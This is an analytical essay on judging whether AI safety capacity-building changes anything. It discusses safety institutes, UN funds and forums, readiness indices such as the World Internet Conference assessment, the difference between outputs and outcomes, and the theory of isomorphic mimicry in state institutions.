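# How to tell whether international AI safety capacity-building changes anything

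## What AI safety capacity-building is and how its results are described

Capacity-building is outside help meant to make a country's institutions or people better able to do a job. In AI safety, the job is judging and governing the risks of AI, which requires finding out what a new model can do, working out whether it is dangerous, and having the staff and legal powers to act on the answer. Governments, UN bodies and foundations pay for this help, and most of it is only a few years old.

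Published accounts of AI safety capacity-building mostly record what took place, such as how many officials attended and how many countries asked for advice. It is harder to find out whether anybody became safer or better able to control AI, and people who fund and study the work disagree about how to tell.

### The kinds of work and who pays for them

Safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, do the most technical work in the field. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Five other jurisdictions followed with an institute or something similar, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS. The institutes mainly evaluate models, testing whether one could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make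 a biological weapon. They also do research, help write standards and connect governments with industry. IAPS notes that the British, American and Japanese institutes have no power to regulate. A company or a minister has to fix any problem they find, so judging what an institute has achieved requires looking at what companies and ministers did.

A country that sets up an AI safety institute mostly builds capacity with its own money. Help across borders comes through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America or South Asia. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,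 Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK's own AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, after completing their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to decide what an evaluation is for, keep results comparable, keep usable logs, and do capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Members also run joint testing exercises, in which several institutes share the work of evaluating a model.

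UN agencies work with a much wider set of countries, and on more basic things. The UN Development Programme assesses how ready a country is for AI, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) set up an AI Skills Coalition, and UNESCO has a programme on AI for the public sector. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, gives these examples. It also lists Artificial Intelligence for Development, a research programme for lower-income countries, among the projects that development banks and member states fund.

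Policy advice usually aims at a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had none. In September 2026 the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies launched a tool to help governments write a strategy, with Lesotho as the first user. The office's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026) describes the goal as "an adopted, costed and achievable national AI strategy", which is more demanding than a strategy of any sort but is still a document.

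Fellowships are at an earlier stage. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group, proposed a network of development centres and a fellowship scheme that would place people in universities and technology companies, GZERO Media reported. By July 2026 more than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building.

The UN's fund for this work is small. By March 2026, donors had committed $8.6 million to the Digital Cooperation Fund, which covers AI governance and several other digital subjects. The Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) lists Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network among the donors. The UN's digital office, which leads several of the Fund's projects, has only a handful of secured posts and relies heavily on voluntary contributions, according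 to Tech Policy Press. It therefore has to keep persuading its donors, which is probably part of the reason its reports read as they do.

### The Global Fund, the Geneva Dialogue and the Shanghai agreement

The advisory body also asked for a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". In July 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, put its initial size at $1 billion to $3 billion. His report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, and the fund would move a group of them from the lowest tier, "AI nascent", to the next within two to four years. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he set the target at $3 billion, according to the text the United Nations published. That is about 350 times what donors have committed to the Digital Cooperation Fund.

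By July 2026 the fund had a target but did not yet exist. Guterres promised to submit his recommendations for it "shortly" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental body of developing countries, asked for "the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its statement to the same meeting. In his 2025 report, the Secretary-General mentions a $60 billion fund that an African summit resolved to create, and warns that several such announcements came with no clear source of funding.

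It is also unclear how much of a Global Fund would go to safety. Guterres describes its purpose as skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". A country could acquire all of these and still have nobody who can tell whether a model is dangerous. His 2025 report does include training for legislators and regulators, so there is some overlap with safety. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A programme may deliver what governments asked for very well and still add little to anyone's ability to manage AI risk.

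The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue is a forum for discussion that produces nothing binding, and that the co-chairs' summary carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate it. The co-chairs released that summary in September. One point of agreement they identified was that countries need "capacity, not access alone", as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts it.

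Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the organisers with drawing more than half of the written suggestions from Asia and Africa. They object that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into commitments and that the United States did not take part. They also argue that another venue adds little because researchers and civil society had already documented many of the harms discussed there. The Dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027.

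Nine days after the Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists its aims as international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. More governments, including Vietnam, Togo and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had just become the first to approve the agreement at home. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports that China wants the organisation to concentrate on building capacity in the Global South. It was not yet fully operational, so for now there is little to count except signatures.

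### What the reports count

Even attendance figures for the Geneva Dialogue differ between sources. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants. One co-chair welcomed "nearly 4,000" in his opening speech, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 2,200 people from over 100 countries. These may be counts of different things, such as registrations and people in the building, and a reader would need to know which is which to compare this year's attendance with next year's.

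In its annual report, the Digital Cooperation Fund at one point counts requests for help as results. One of its projects is a set of safeguards for digital public infrastructure, meaning systems such as digital identity and payments. Nine countries are implementing the safeguards and 16 more have asked for support. The Fund accurately describes these 25 countries as "implementing or requesting support", but elsewhere in the report it describes them as 25 governments "now building against the Framework". This project is not about AI safety, but the Fund also pays for AI governance work and describes it in the same style.

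The clearest case is a UN page that tracks promises from the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. One promise, on increasing investment in AI capacity-building, asked the Secretary-General to submit a report on financing options. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* accurately marks this milestone "Completed", because he submitted the report. But the investment has not arrived, and the UN says on the same page that without it, capacity-building will stay out of reach for many countries.

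UN officials are aware of the gap. In the 2025 financing report, the Secretary-General lists the lack of a shared understanding of which measures work as one of the risks of the current rush of programmes. He recommends that a Global Fund report each year on how countries' AI capability has changed and how those changes have affected development, alongside independent evaluations. The fund does not exist yet, but this is a better standard than the one UN bodies now apply to themselves.

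### One programme, followed from money to safety

Evaluators describe a programme's logic as a results chain, which runs from inputs through outputs and outcomes to impact. In an imaginary example, a foundation gives $2 million for a six-month course to teach 20 officials from ten governments to evaluate AI models.

The inputs are the money, the teachers and the computing time. The outputs are what the programme produces, in this case a course and 20 officials with certificates. Getting from inputs to outputs depends on teaching the right material to the right people. The organisers control nearly everything at this stage, but a ministry may send whoever is free that month, and the exercises may use models that are a year old and therefore well behind current ones.

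Outcomes are changes in what people or institutions outside the programme's control do or can do. The earliest outcome would be that the officials can now evaluate a model competently, on the assumption that attending the course taught them how. This assumption can fail for capability elicitation, for example. An official who is bad at it will test a dangerous model clumsily, see it fail the test, and report that it is harmless, yet the attendance figures would be the same as if the official had learned to do it well.

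Even if the officials learned the skill, they can use it at home only if they stay in government (AI companies may pay several times as much) and their ministry has a budget and some access to the models. A company that lets the British institute test a model before release has no particular reason to do the same for a small country with two trained evaluators.

A finding also has to change somebody's decision. Even a technically excellent evaluation can go unused if nobody planned to act on it. At the Seoul meeting, the French institute published advice on this for evaluators with limited resources. It recommended settling beforehand which decision the test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step.

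Impact is the final change in the world, which in this case is less harm from AI. The assumption at this last link is that the decision affects the source of the harm. But if the ministry bars a risky model from government use, criminals can still use it from abroad. The harms that worry safety researchers most are also rare or have not happened, so ten years without one would look much the same whether or not the programme worked.

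That makes five links, so an output count is weak evidence of impact. If each assumption has a 70 per cent chance of holding, a figure invented for illustration, and the chances are independent, all five hold with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The chances are probably not independent, since a government that picks its trainees carefully is also more likely to keep them, and this would raise the figure. A funder who sees only the certificates has evidence about only the start of the chain, where things are least likely to go wrong.

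### Counterfactual, attribution and contribution

Even if everything in the chain happens, the course may not have caused it. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. Some of the ten governments may have been about to hire evaluators anyway.

Attribution means estimating how much of a change a programme caused, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose that two years after the course, six of the ten governments run their own evaluations, and so do four of ten very similar governments that sent nobody. The estimated effect of the course is then about two governments, and an annual report that credits it with all six overstates the effect threefold. Contribution is the weaker claim that the programme was one of several real causes of the change.

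The Digital Cooperation Fund makes this weaker kind of claim when it reports that it "contributed to" the adoption of the resolution that created the Geneva Dialogue. This could well be true. As evidence, the Fund says its project kept experts and officials engaged while member states negotiated, but that would also be true if the resolution had been going to pass anyway. The Fund makes a stronger, counterfactual claim about the infrastructure safeguards. It says that without its investment, those 25 governments would have had no agreed global standard to build against, but it offers no comparison to support this.

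### What is in dispute

The oldest disagreement is over whether a country that acquires an institute, a strategy and trained staff will eventually be able to do the work they are meant for. People who expect this have a reason to count strategies and institutes, and to compile the readiness indices that rank countries by them. Some development researchers argue instead that an institution can survive by looking like a working one without functioning as one, which they call isomorphic mimicry.

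There is also a dispute about whether anyone can show that capacity-building caused a change. Only a few dozen governments are doing serious work on AI risk, and they are all exposed to the same news about AI, so an unaffected comparison group is hard to find. One response is to show only that a programme contributed to a change. The worry is that people can say this of almost any programme and almost any change that happened around it.

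People in the field also disagree about whether taking part builds ability. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, told its opening session that effective participation takes much more than being in the room, including skills, institutions and finance. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a side event in Geneva concluded that AI governance forums had not got from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for the communities that AI affects. The same doubt applies to joint testing, where a less experienced institute might learn to evaluate models or might mostly watch others do it.

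A measure may become unreliable once money depends on it. The Secretary-General's 2025 report suggests that a Global Fund could pay out as countries reach "specific AI capacity milestones", on the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, so that funding rewards results instead of activity. The report says most countries in the lowest tier have no national AI strategy, or have one with no clear plan to carry it out. If a grant depends on leaving that tier, the cheapest way for a country to qualify is to hire a consultant to write the strategy and the plan.

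## The case for counting institutions, policies and training

Funders have reasonable grounds to keep counting strategies and institutes, even though they know that a consultant can write a strategy. An official deciding where to send money this year cannot wait to see which countries cope well with a dangerous model in 2035, but can find out fairly quickly which have an AI law, a regulator and a body that tests models.

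### Why funders and index makers count

Effects on safety may take years to appear, and grants usually run out sooner. According to the University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025), the university and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. The technology news site ITWeb reported that the hub would spend three years on research, training and policy work. If one of its students joins a regulator and helps to keep an unsafe system off the market, that will probably happen after the three years are over. Funders who looked only at final effects would have no evidence while there was still time to change the programme. By counting courses and papers, they can at least check whether the hub is running.

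Index makers apply similar reasoning to whole countries. A readiness index scores how prepared a country is to govern AI, usually from public documents. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index at the consultancy Oxford Insights, argue that success in AI is "not an overnight phenomenon" and needs long-term direction and investment. If so, it makes sense to look for that direction and investment before looking for success.

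Counting also takes less work than sending examiners to watch officials in 195 countries evaluate a model. Oxford Insights used a team of 17 to score that many countries on 69 indicators, or about 13,500 values. The results are easy to check because a country either has a law on AI or does not, and a government that disagrees with its score can point to the law. An expert's general impression that a ministry is weak is much harder to dispute.

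Countries can compare themselves with their neighbours because the same facts can be looked up everywhere. The Global Center on AI Governance produces another index, whose purpose AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* describes as informing debate and encouraging governments to strengthen their commitments. AI4D, the Artificial Intelligence for Development programme, funds that index and the Cape Town hub. An official who wants a budget for an AI regulator probably finds it useful to show a finance minister that a neighbouring country already has one.

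The best argument for counting is that some outputs are preconditions for everything else. If nobody in a country is responsible for AI, there is nobody to send on a training course or to receive a warning from a foreign institute. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 financing report, quoted by the South Centre, envisages a Global Fund that secures a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in every country, alongside a national AI strategy. Iida and colleagues build the same idea into their index as a theory of change. Governments first develop the capacity to make policy, then use it to set rules and secure infrastructure, which allows AI to spread through public services and the economy in ways that benefit the public. On this view, a missing strategy is worth recording because the later steps depend on it.

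### How the World Internet Conference scores a country

Oxford Insights assesses how well a government can harness AI for the public's benefit, which is much broader than safety. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is closer to the subject because it assesses how prepared 24 countries are to deal with risks from the most capable AI systems. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that brings together governments, companies and researchers. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, and one of the three co-leads was from the University of Cambridge.

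The assessment has three levels. At the top are six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation, such as laws, regulators and standards
- technical safety and evaluation, meaning the ability to research, test and control AI systems
- verification and compliance, or checking that companies do what they promised
- watching for risks and responding to incidents
- accountability, including for AI agents, open models and supply chains
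- international cooperation, capacity-building and public participation

These divide into 22 indicators, and the indicators into 130 facts, each marked "Yes" or "No". Across 24 countries, that makes 3,120 judgments. For each one, the assessors recorded the document, its publisher, date and web address.

The assessors then give each country a tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, regardless of its total number of yes answers. On the indicator for laws and policies, a national AI strategy and a set of ethical principles earn only a C. A country gets a B if it has AI-specific legislation, binding rules, or a bill that has gone to the legislature. It gets an A if a regulator has also opened an investigation into a particular AI product or taken action against one.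 An S requires, among other things, binding obligations on general-purpose models and an actual penalty or ban. The assessors describe countries in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". That description is generous, because a country can reach tier A with only a bill and an investigation.

One indicator deals directly with capacity-building and is based on five facts: whether public institutions train people at home in AI safety or governance, whether the government runs or funds programmes for other countries, whether public bodies publish guidance or teaching materials, whether domestic institutions offer tools that others can use, and whether anybody keeps all this up to date. A country with all five gets an S, one with the first four gets an A, and one with training at home and some published guidance gets a B. Elsewhere in the framework, a training programme for civil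 servants counts towards the indicator on government resources.

All five facts concern what a country supplies. A government that hosts a workshop for 30 foreign officials gets credit whether or not they learn anything, and the officials' own governments get no credit on this indicator even if they learn a great deal. The assessors seem aware that supply is only part of what matters. Their recommendations for future cooperation suggest looking at whether people use and maintain the tools they receive, which is an outcome that the five facts leave out.

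The evidence comes from public sources, such as legal databases, regulators' announcements, the membership lists of international bodies and the software site GitHub. The assessors used news coverage to find leads and original documents to decide the answer. Laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026, and actions such as enforcement or emergency exercises had to fall between January 2024 and that date. General cybersecurity or privacy rules counted only if they mentioned AI. Where an indicator concerned implementation, the assessors wanted a record of action, because adopting a rule "is not equivalent to implementation". The assessment is therefore a better measure than a plain count of strategies.

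### What the assessment found

Of the six dimensions, countries were strongest on institutions and organisation, and weaker on technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent of countries, seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, controlling how systems are deployed, governing data and supply chains, or holding joint exercises across borders.

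These figures are easier to interpret alongside the tier conditions, so the table below shows the share of countries in tier S or A next to the minimum a country needs for an A.

| Indicator | Share in tier S or A | Least needed for an A |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | About two-thirds | National AI standards (copies of international ones count), a participating seat on the main international AI standards committee, and one supporting arrangement such as a published plan |
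| Taking part in international mechanisms | More than half | Participation in UN, OECD or UNESCO work on AI, the same committee seat, and one further item, such as having hosted an AI summit |
| Responding to incidents | Around 40% | An emergency plan that covers AI, an exercise or a real response, and some coordination, review or recovery |
| Reporting incidents | About a quarter | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of a specific incident |
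| Cross-border warnings and exercises | Fewer than 30% | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or a joint notice |
| Controlling deployment | About one-fifth | Rules on approval or risk reduction, arrangements for suspending a system, and a case since 2024 in which an authority intervened |

The shares are generally high where a country can qualify with memberships and documents, and low where qualifying requires practical action. This may be because governments are better at setting things up than at operating them, which is roughly what the World Internet Conference concludes. But the conditions for an A are also stricter on the practical indicators, which would produce the same pattern even if governments were equally good at both. The published shares are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

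On deployment control, a country with excellent powers to suspend a dangerous system cannot get an A if it has had no occasion to use them since 2024. Authorities that blocked a chatbot for political reasons might earn their country an A, because the criteria do not mention the reason for the restriction. The one-fifth figure therefore partly measures how often governments have intervened rather than how well they could.

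High-income countries were better prepared overall, and the two poorer groups were about equally prepared. The poorest group consisted of three countries: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The World Internet Conference chose its sample partly by how much public information was available. That is sensible if the assessors have only public information, but it also means that the assessment provides little evidence about the countries that most capacity-building is for. Ethiopia is the only one of the UN's least developed countries in the sample.

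The World Internet Conference warns against treating its results as a "judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity". It publishes no overall scores and states that a "No" means only that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched. Both cautions are right, but some readers will still count the S tiers to rank countries.

### Sorting the UK institute's 2025 review

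A programme's own reports require more careful reading than an index, because they mix outputs with outcomes and rarely label them. Diplomats also use "outcomes" for things an evaluator would call outputs. For example, the South Centre's May 2026 brief on AI summits, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, includes among its "outcomes" the declaration that 92 countries had signed by March after the New Delhi summit.

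The UK AI Security Institute is a good test because it is probably the best-resourced body of its kind and has more to report than most. The table below sorts the ten achievements listed in *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025).

| Achievement | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published its first Frontier AI Trends Report | Output | The institute wrote and released it. Beaumont names no decision that changed as a result |
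| 2. Tested more models than before, passing 30 in total | Output | Testing is the institute's own work, though companies have to cooperate |
| 3. Developed new evaluation methods | Output | This becomes an outcome when other evaluators adopt the methods |
| 4. Found vulnerabilities and helped to fix them | Outcome in part | Finding a flaw is an output, but a company that fixes it has changed its product |
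| 5. Expanded its free testing tools | Outcome in part | Releasing a tool is an output. Governments, companies and academics chose to use these |
| 6. Invested in programmes for the wider field | Output | Thousands of proposals came in, which shows mainly that researchers want support |
| 7. Ran exercises and briefings for government | Output | Faster coordination in a crisis would be an outcome, and Beaumont offers no evidence of it yet |
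| 8. Advanced the international network of institutes | Output | The stated change is a new name and a shared commitment to rigorous methods |
| 9. Signed a research partnership with Google DeepMind and deepened others | Borderline | A company agreed to share data that it controls, but an agreement is still a document |
| 10. Improved its own strategy, culture and leadership | Input | These are things the institute works with |

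Six of the ten are outputs and two are partly outcomes. The institute could hardly have found vulnerabilities without testing models first, so this count is not a criticism of it. Several of the outputs are clearly steps towards the outcomes, as people who defend counting outputs would expect.

Nearly all the numbers, however, measure the institute's output rather than what changed outside it. Beaumont reports more than 30 models, a persuasion study with over 76,000 participants and 62,000 vulnerabilities from a single exercise, but doesn't say how many vulnerabilities companies fixed or how many governments use the testing tools. Those figures would be harder to collect, and some may be confidential.

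Whether something counts as an input or an output can also depend on whose programme is under review. A stronger team is an input for the institute, but the ministers who fund the institute could fairly list the team as an output of their own, because their money paid for it.

### Sorting the Cape Town programme's targets

The Cape Town hub is much smaller and younger, and it published its targets in advance, which makes it easier to hold to account. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the UK Foreign Office fund it. IDRC describes it as the twelfth AI lab in its African network and the first devoted to policy and governance, so the funders had no close precedent when they set expectations. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists planned activities including university courses in AI safety, workshops on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), a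 curriculum for African policymakers and quarterly hackathons.

The UCT AI Initiative groups its targets under three headings, one of which is knowledge. Under that heading it promises at least six publications, technical innovations, and research with affected communities. These are all outputs, because its own staff and students can produce them whether or not anybody reads or uses them.

The hub's capacity-building target is training that reaches more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries. This is also an output, because "reaching" researchers requires only that they attend, whether the training is a single afternoon or a full degree. The hub hopes the training will lead to "enhanced representation of African perspectives" in global AI governance. That would be an outcome, since it depends on whom other people invite and listen to, but the hub gives no figure or baseline for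 it.

The third heading is policy, where the hub aims for "tangible influence on policy processes in at least 2 African countries". This is a real outcome target, and the hub deserves credit for setting one, but "tangible" is vague. It clearly covers a ministry that rewrites a procurement rule after reading the hub's research, but on a loose reading it could also cover an official who invites a researcher to a consultation and ignores the advice. The hub could easily fix this by stating now which two countries it means and what sort of decision would qualify. It also lists five "domains of change", from knowledge and evidence to global rule-shaping, but these are headings for its work and set no targets.

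The Global Center on AI Governance, which co-leads the hub, illustrates how programmes tend to report their work once they are under way. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists over 150 people trained, more than 70 speaking engagements and over 45 publications. The Center's free online course had room for 200 people but accepted more than 1,000 registrants because of high demand. The Center does not say how many finished. It reports that the hub had a well-attended launch and has begun working with community groups on a register of AI harms to women and girls.

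The Center also uses citations of its Global Index as one measure of impact, and counts more than 30 publications that referred to it. Citations are outcomes in a weak sense, because other people chose to make them, but they don't show that any AI system became safer.

### What a count can and cannot establish

The precondition argument is much stronger when an institution is missing than when it exists. If a country needs a regulator before it can order a company to withdraw a model, an assessor who correctly finds no regulator knows that the country cannot give the order. Finding a regulator shows only that this particular obstacle is gone. Counts are therefore good at showing where the gaps are. The World Internet Conference's most useful finding may be that so few countries have a working system for reporting AI incidents, because a funder could act on it immediately.

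The presence of a policy is limited evidence that anyone is implementing it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, from the EU-Africa Chamber, reports that researchers for the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in July 2026, found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45 per cent in countries of the Global South. Financial Nigeria reported that 78 per cent of frameworks in the Global South are also non-binding. Rachel Adams, who heads the Center that produces the index, described a gap between responsible AI "as a commitment" and "as a capability", African Wireless Communications (2026) reported. Even "implementation" here means only that somebody acted on the framework, not that the action worked.

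Egypt shows how far a country's policy capacity can exceed its overall AI readiness. In the 2025 Oxford Insights index, it scored the maximum 100 for policy capacity, level with the UK, Australia and Serbia. Its overall score was 57.5, which put it 51st of 195 countries, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. The index recorded both the strength and the weakness, but a funder who looked only at the policy score would think that Egypt and the UK were equally well placed.

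The usual lists also probably include things that are not preconditions. Evaluating a model, for example, requires skilled staff and access to the model, but not a national AI strategy. Money and people are closer to being requirements. Yet a country can get an A on the World Internet Conference's indicator for government resources without a dedicated budget for AI governance, provided it has a responsible body, rules for the government's own use of AI and, for instance, a training programme for civil servants.

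The evidence of gaps can also mislead, because a "No" may only mean that nobody published anything. Beaumont mentions exercises that the UK institute ran with national security partners. A country that held similar exercises and kept quiet about them would look unprepared. Iida and colleagues concede that their index probably understates China's position, partly because the government discloses so little. The same problem must affect poorer countries whose ministries rarely update their websites, and they are less likely to have anyone correct the record.

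Comparisons between countries are less reliable than the rankings make them appear. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared the scores from five well-known indices and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Adding two indices of AI governance lowered the average to 0.33. India's best and worst ranks across the seven were 61 places apart. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the indices are designed to measure different things. The two most concerned with government and institutions, from Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund, had a correlation of 0.93. But even on innovation and research, which six of the indices cover, the average correlation was only 0.58.

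Index makers also have to decide what deserves credit. The governance index from Fudan University in Shanghai credits countries for supplying openly downloadable models and for helping the Global South with digital infrastructure. This choice is defensible, but it also rewards things that China does a lot of, and an American index maker might just as sincerely choose differently.

Comparing results over time requires using the same indicators each year. Between 2024 and 2025, China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Oxford Insights index, and Egypt rose from 65th to 51st. But Oxford Insights changed both the question behind the index and the methodology for the 2025 edition. Some of these gains may be real progress, but the ranks alone cannot show how much.

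Counting reach also favours broad, shallow programmes over narrow, intensive ones. In ITU's online map of UN capacity-building, UNESCO reports having trained judges and other judicial staff in more than 165 countries. The same map includes a project in Mongolia that put officers from six law-enforcement and intelligence agencies through three workshops over six months, with the same people returning each time to practise on human-trafficking cases. By number of countries, UNESCO's programme is more than 165 times as large. The officials would have to be tested to find out which programme left them able to do something new, but it may well be the Mongolian one.

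Counting still has some use, and in a programme's first year there may be little else to report. But the argument that it is too early to look for effects weakens each year. The UK institute is already three years old, and the Cape Town hub's three years end in 2028. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) proposes that governments and institutes continually measure whether countries have the institutional capacity to carry out the strategies they adopt. A funder could start now by asking each country with a strategy to name one decision that an official made differently because of it.

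## The case that institutions can look right and do little

Some development researchers would expect many governments to struggle with that question. Donors have spent decades helping poorer countries set up courts, budget offices and school systems. Many of these bodies have modern laws and sensible organisation charts but do little of the work they were set up to do. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, researchers at Harvard and the World Bank, blame isomorphic mimicry, which means copying an institution's form without its function. If they are right, a new AI strategy or safety institute may be an early step towards competence, but it may also help a government get by without becoming competent.

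### Where the idea comes from

In biology, mimicry is good for the mimic. A butterfly that birds would enjoy eating can survive by looking like one that they avoid.

Sociologists later applied the idea to organisations. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) tried to explain why organisations in the same field become so similar. They argued that the pressure now came mainly from the state and the professions rather than from market competition, and that it took three forms. Coercive pressure comes from somebody the organisation depends on, such as a funder who pays only ministries that have an AI strategy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, as when a government that doesn't know how to test AI models copies one that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share a view of good practice and carry it from job to job.

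On this account, organisations copy each other without evidence that copying will improve their work, though it might. The claim that copying does serious harm came later, as Krause (2013) explains in *Of institutions and butterflies*, an Overseas Development Institute note. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) used copying to explain how governments and donors can keep reforming for decades while the state gets hardly any better at its job.

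### How likeness replaces performance

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) gives the fullest account of how institutions can look right and do little. Every organisation needs legitimacy to keep its budget, and it can earn that legitimacy by getting results or by resembling organisations that people already respect.

Funders often make it easier for institutions to look right while doing little. Results usually come after the grant has ended, so funders instead check whether the government passed the law and trained the staff. Pritchett and de Weijer (2010) found in *Fragile States* that donors to the weakest states also counted a change in the law as success.

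A funder can also define a problem as the absence of its favourite solution. Suppose a government leaves roads half finished because its budget swings from year to year. A multi-year budget plan might help. But if the project document describes the problem as "no multi-year budget plan", adopting a plan solves it by definition, whether or not anybody finishes the roads. A funder could easily make the same mistake with the UN's figure that 59 per cent of member states had no AI strategy.

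A country has one police force, one tax office and usually no more than one safety institute. If one of these only looks good, the public cannot go elsewhere, and no rival can show that the job could be done better. Customers would punish such an organisation in a competitive market, where a restaurant with a fine menu and bad food eventually closes.

The head of such an organisation has little reason to improve it. Signing up to a funder's reform brings in money and may help the head's career. Trying something unfamiliar is risky, and if nobody measures results, the head cannot prove that the risk was worth taking. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe a friend who had shown that an unusual classroom method raised children's reading scores and took it to the area's top education official. "Implementing ways to improve learning is not my job," the official replied. He said his job was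 to run the ministry by its existing rules.

Front-line staff then adapt to their managers. A manager who does not measure results can still check whether staff followed procedure, or can promote the people with the best connections. It therefore makes sense for a teacher or an inspector to follow procedure, which protects them from blame, and some will take bribes or stop coming to work. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, researchers and a senior police officer tried several reforms on one group of police and compared them with others who carried on as before. Some of the reforms, including new work schedules, made no difference because the police had not made the changes.

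Once everybody has adapted, it is hard to go back. A new leader who wants results meets resistance from superiors, who cannot tell a good innovation from a reckless one, and from staff, who expect measurement to bring them only trouble. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call this a capability trap: the institution's ability to do its job improves very slowly or not at all, despite repeated reforms. Training does not help much, because lack of skill was not the main problem. Ordinary management may not help either if the problem is severe. *Building State Capability* estimates that an organisation can reduce absence to 5 to 7 per cent, and that one at 12 per cent can recover with better management. But studies of health workers in Rajasthan and Karnataka found absence rates between 40 and 70 per cent, and at that level electronic attendance checks and threats to dock pay had no effect or made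 things worse.

Each step is plausible, but some have much better evidence than others. The story about the education official is only an anecdote. The police experiment is good evidence that staff can ignore a reform their own chief wants, but it doesn't show whether donors caused this, since the same thing can happen in a police force that receives no foreign money.

### How too much work breaks a young institution

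Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe a second way outside help can go wrong, which they call premature load bearing, or giving a young institution the full job of a mature one before it is strong enough. They compare it to driving heavy traffic over a papier-mâché bridge. The institution fails at the job and may also lose what ability it had, because staff learn to ignore rules they cannot follow.

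Their clearest evidence comes from customs. In Kenya and Pakistan, raising the official tariff on a product increased the share of its value that customs officers collected, but only until the official rate reached about 60 per cent. Above that, the share collected stopped rising, so higher tariffs only widened the gap between the official rate and the collected one. A higher tariff gives importers more reason to offer a bribe, and the customs services were not strong enough to resist.

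They also compared 63 countries on how long it takes a firm to get a construction permit. Where the official procedure took less than 200 days, firms reported waiting 58 days on average. Where it took more than 300 days, they reported waiting only 47. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock suggest that when rules go far beyond what officials can enforce, firms stop following them and make private deals instead. This may well be right, but the survey covered only firms that got a permit. In the strictest countries, firms without connections may have given up, which would also make the average wait look short.

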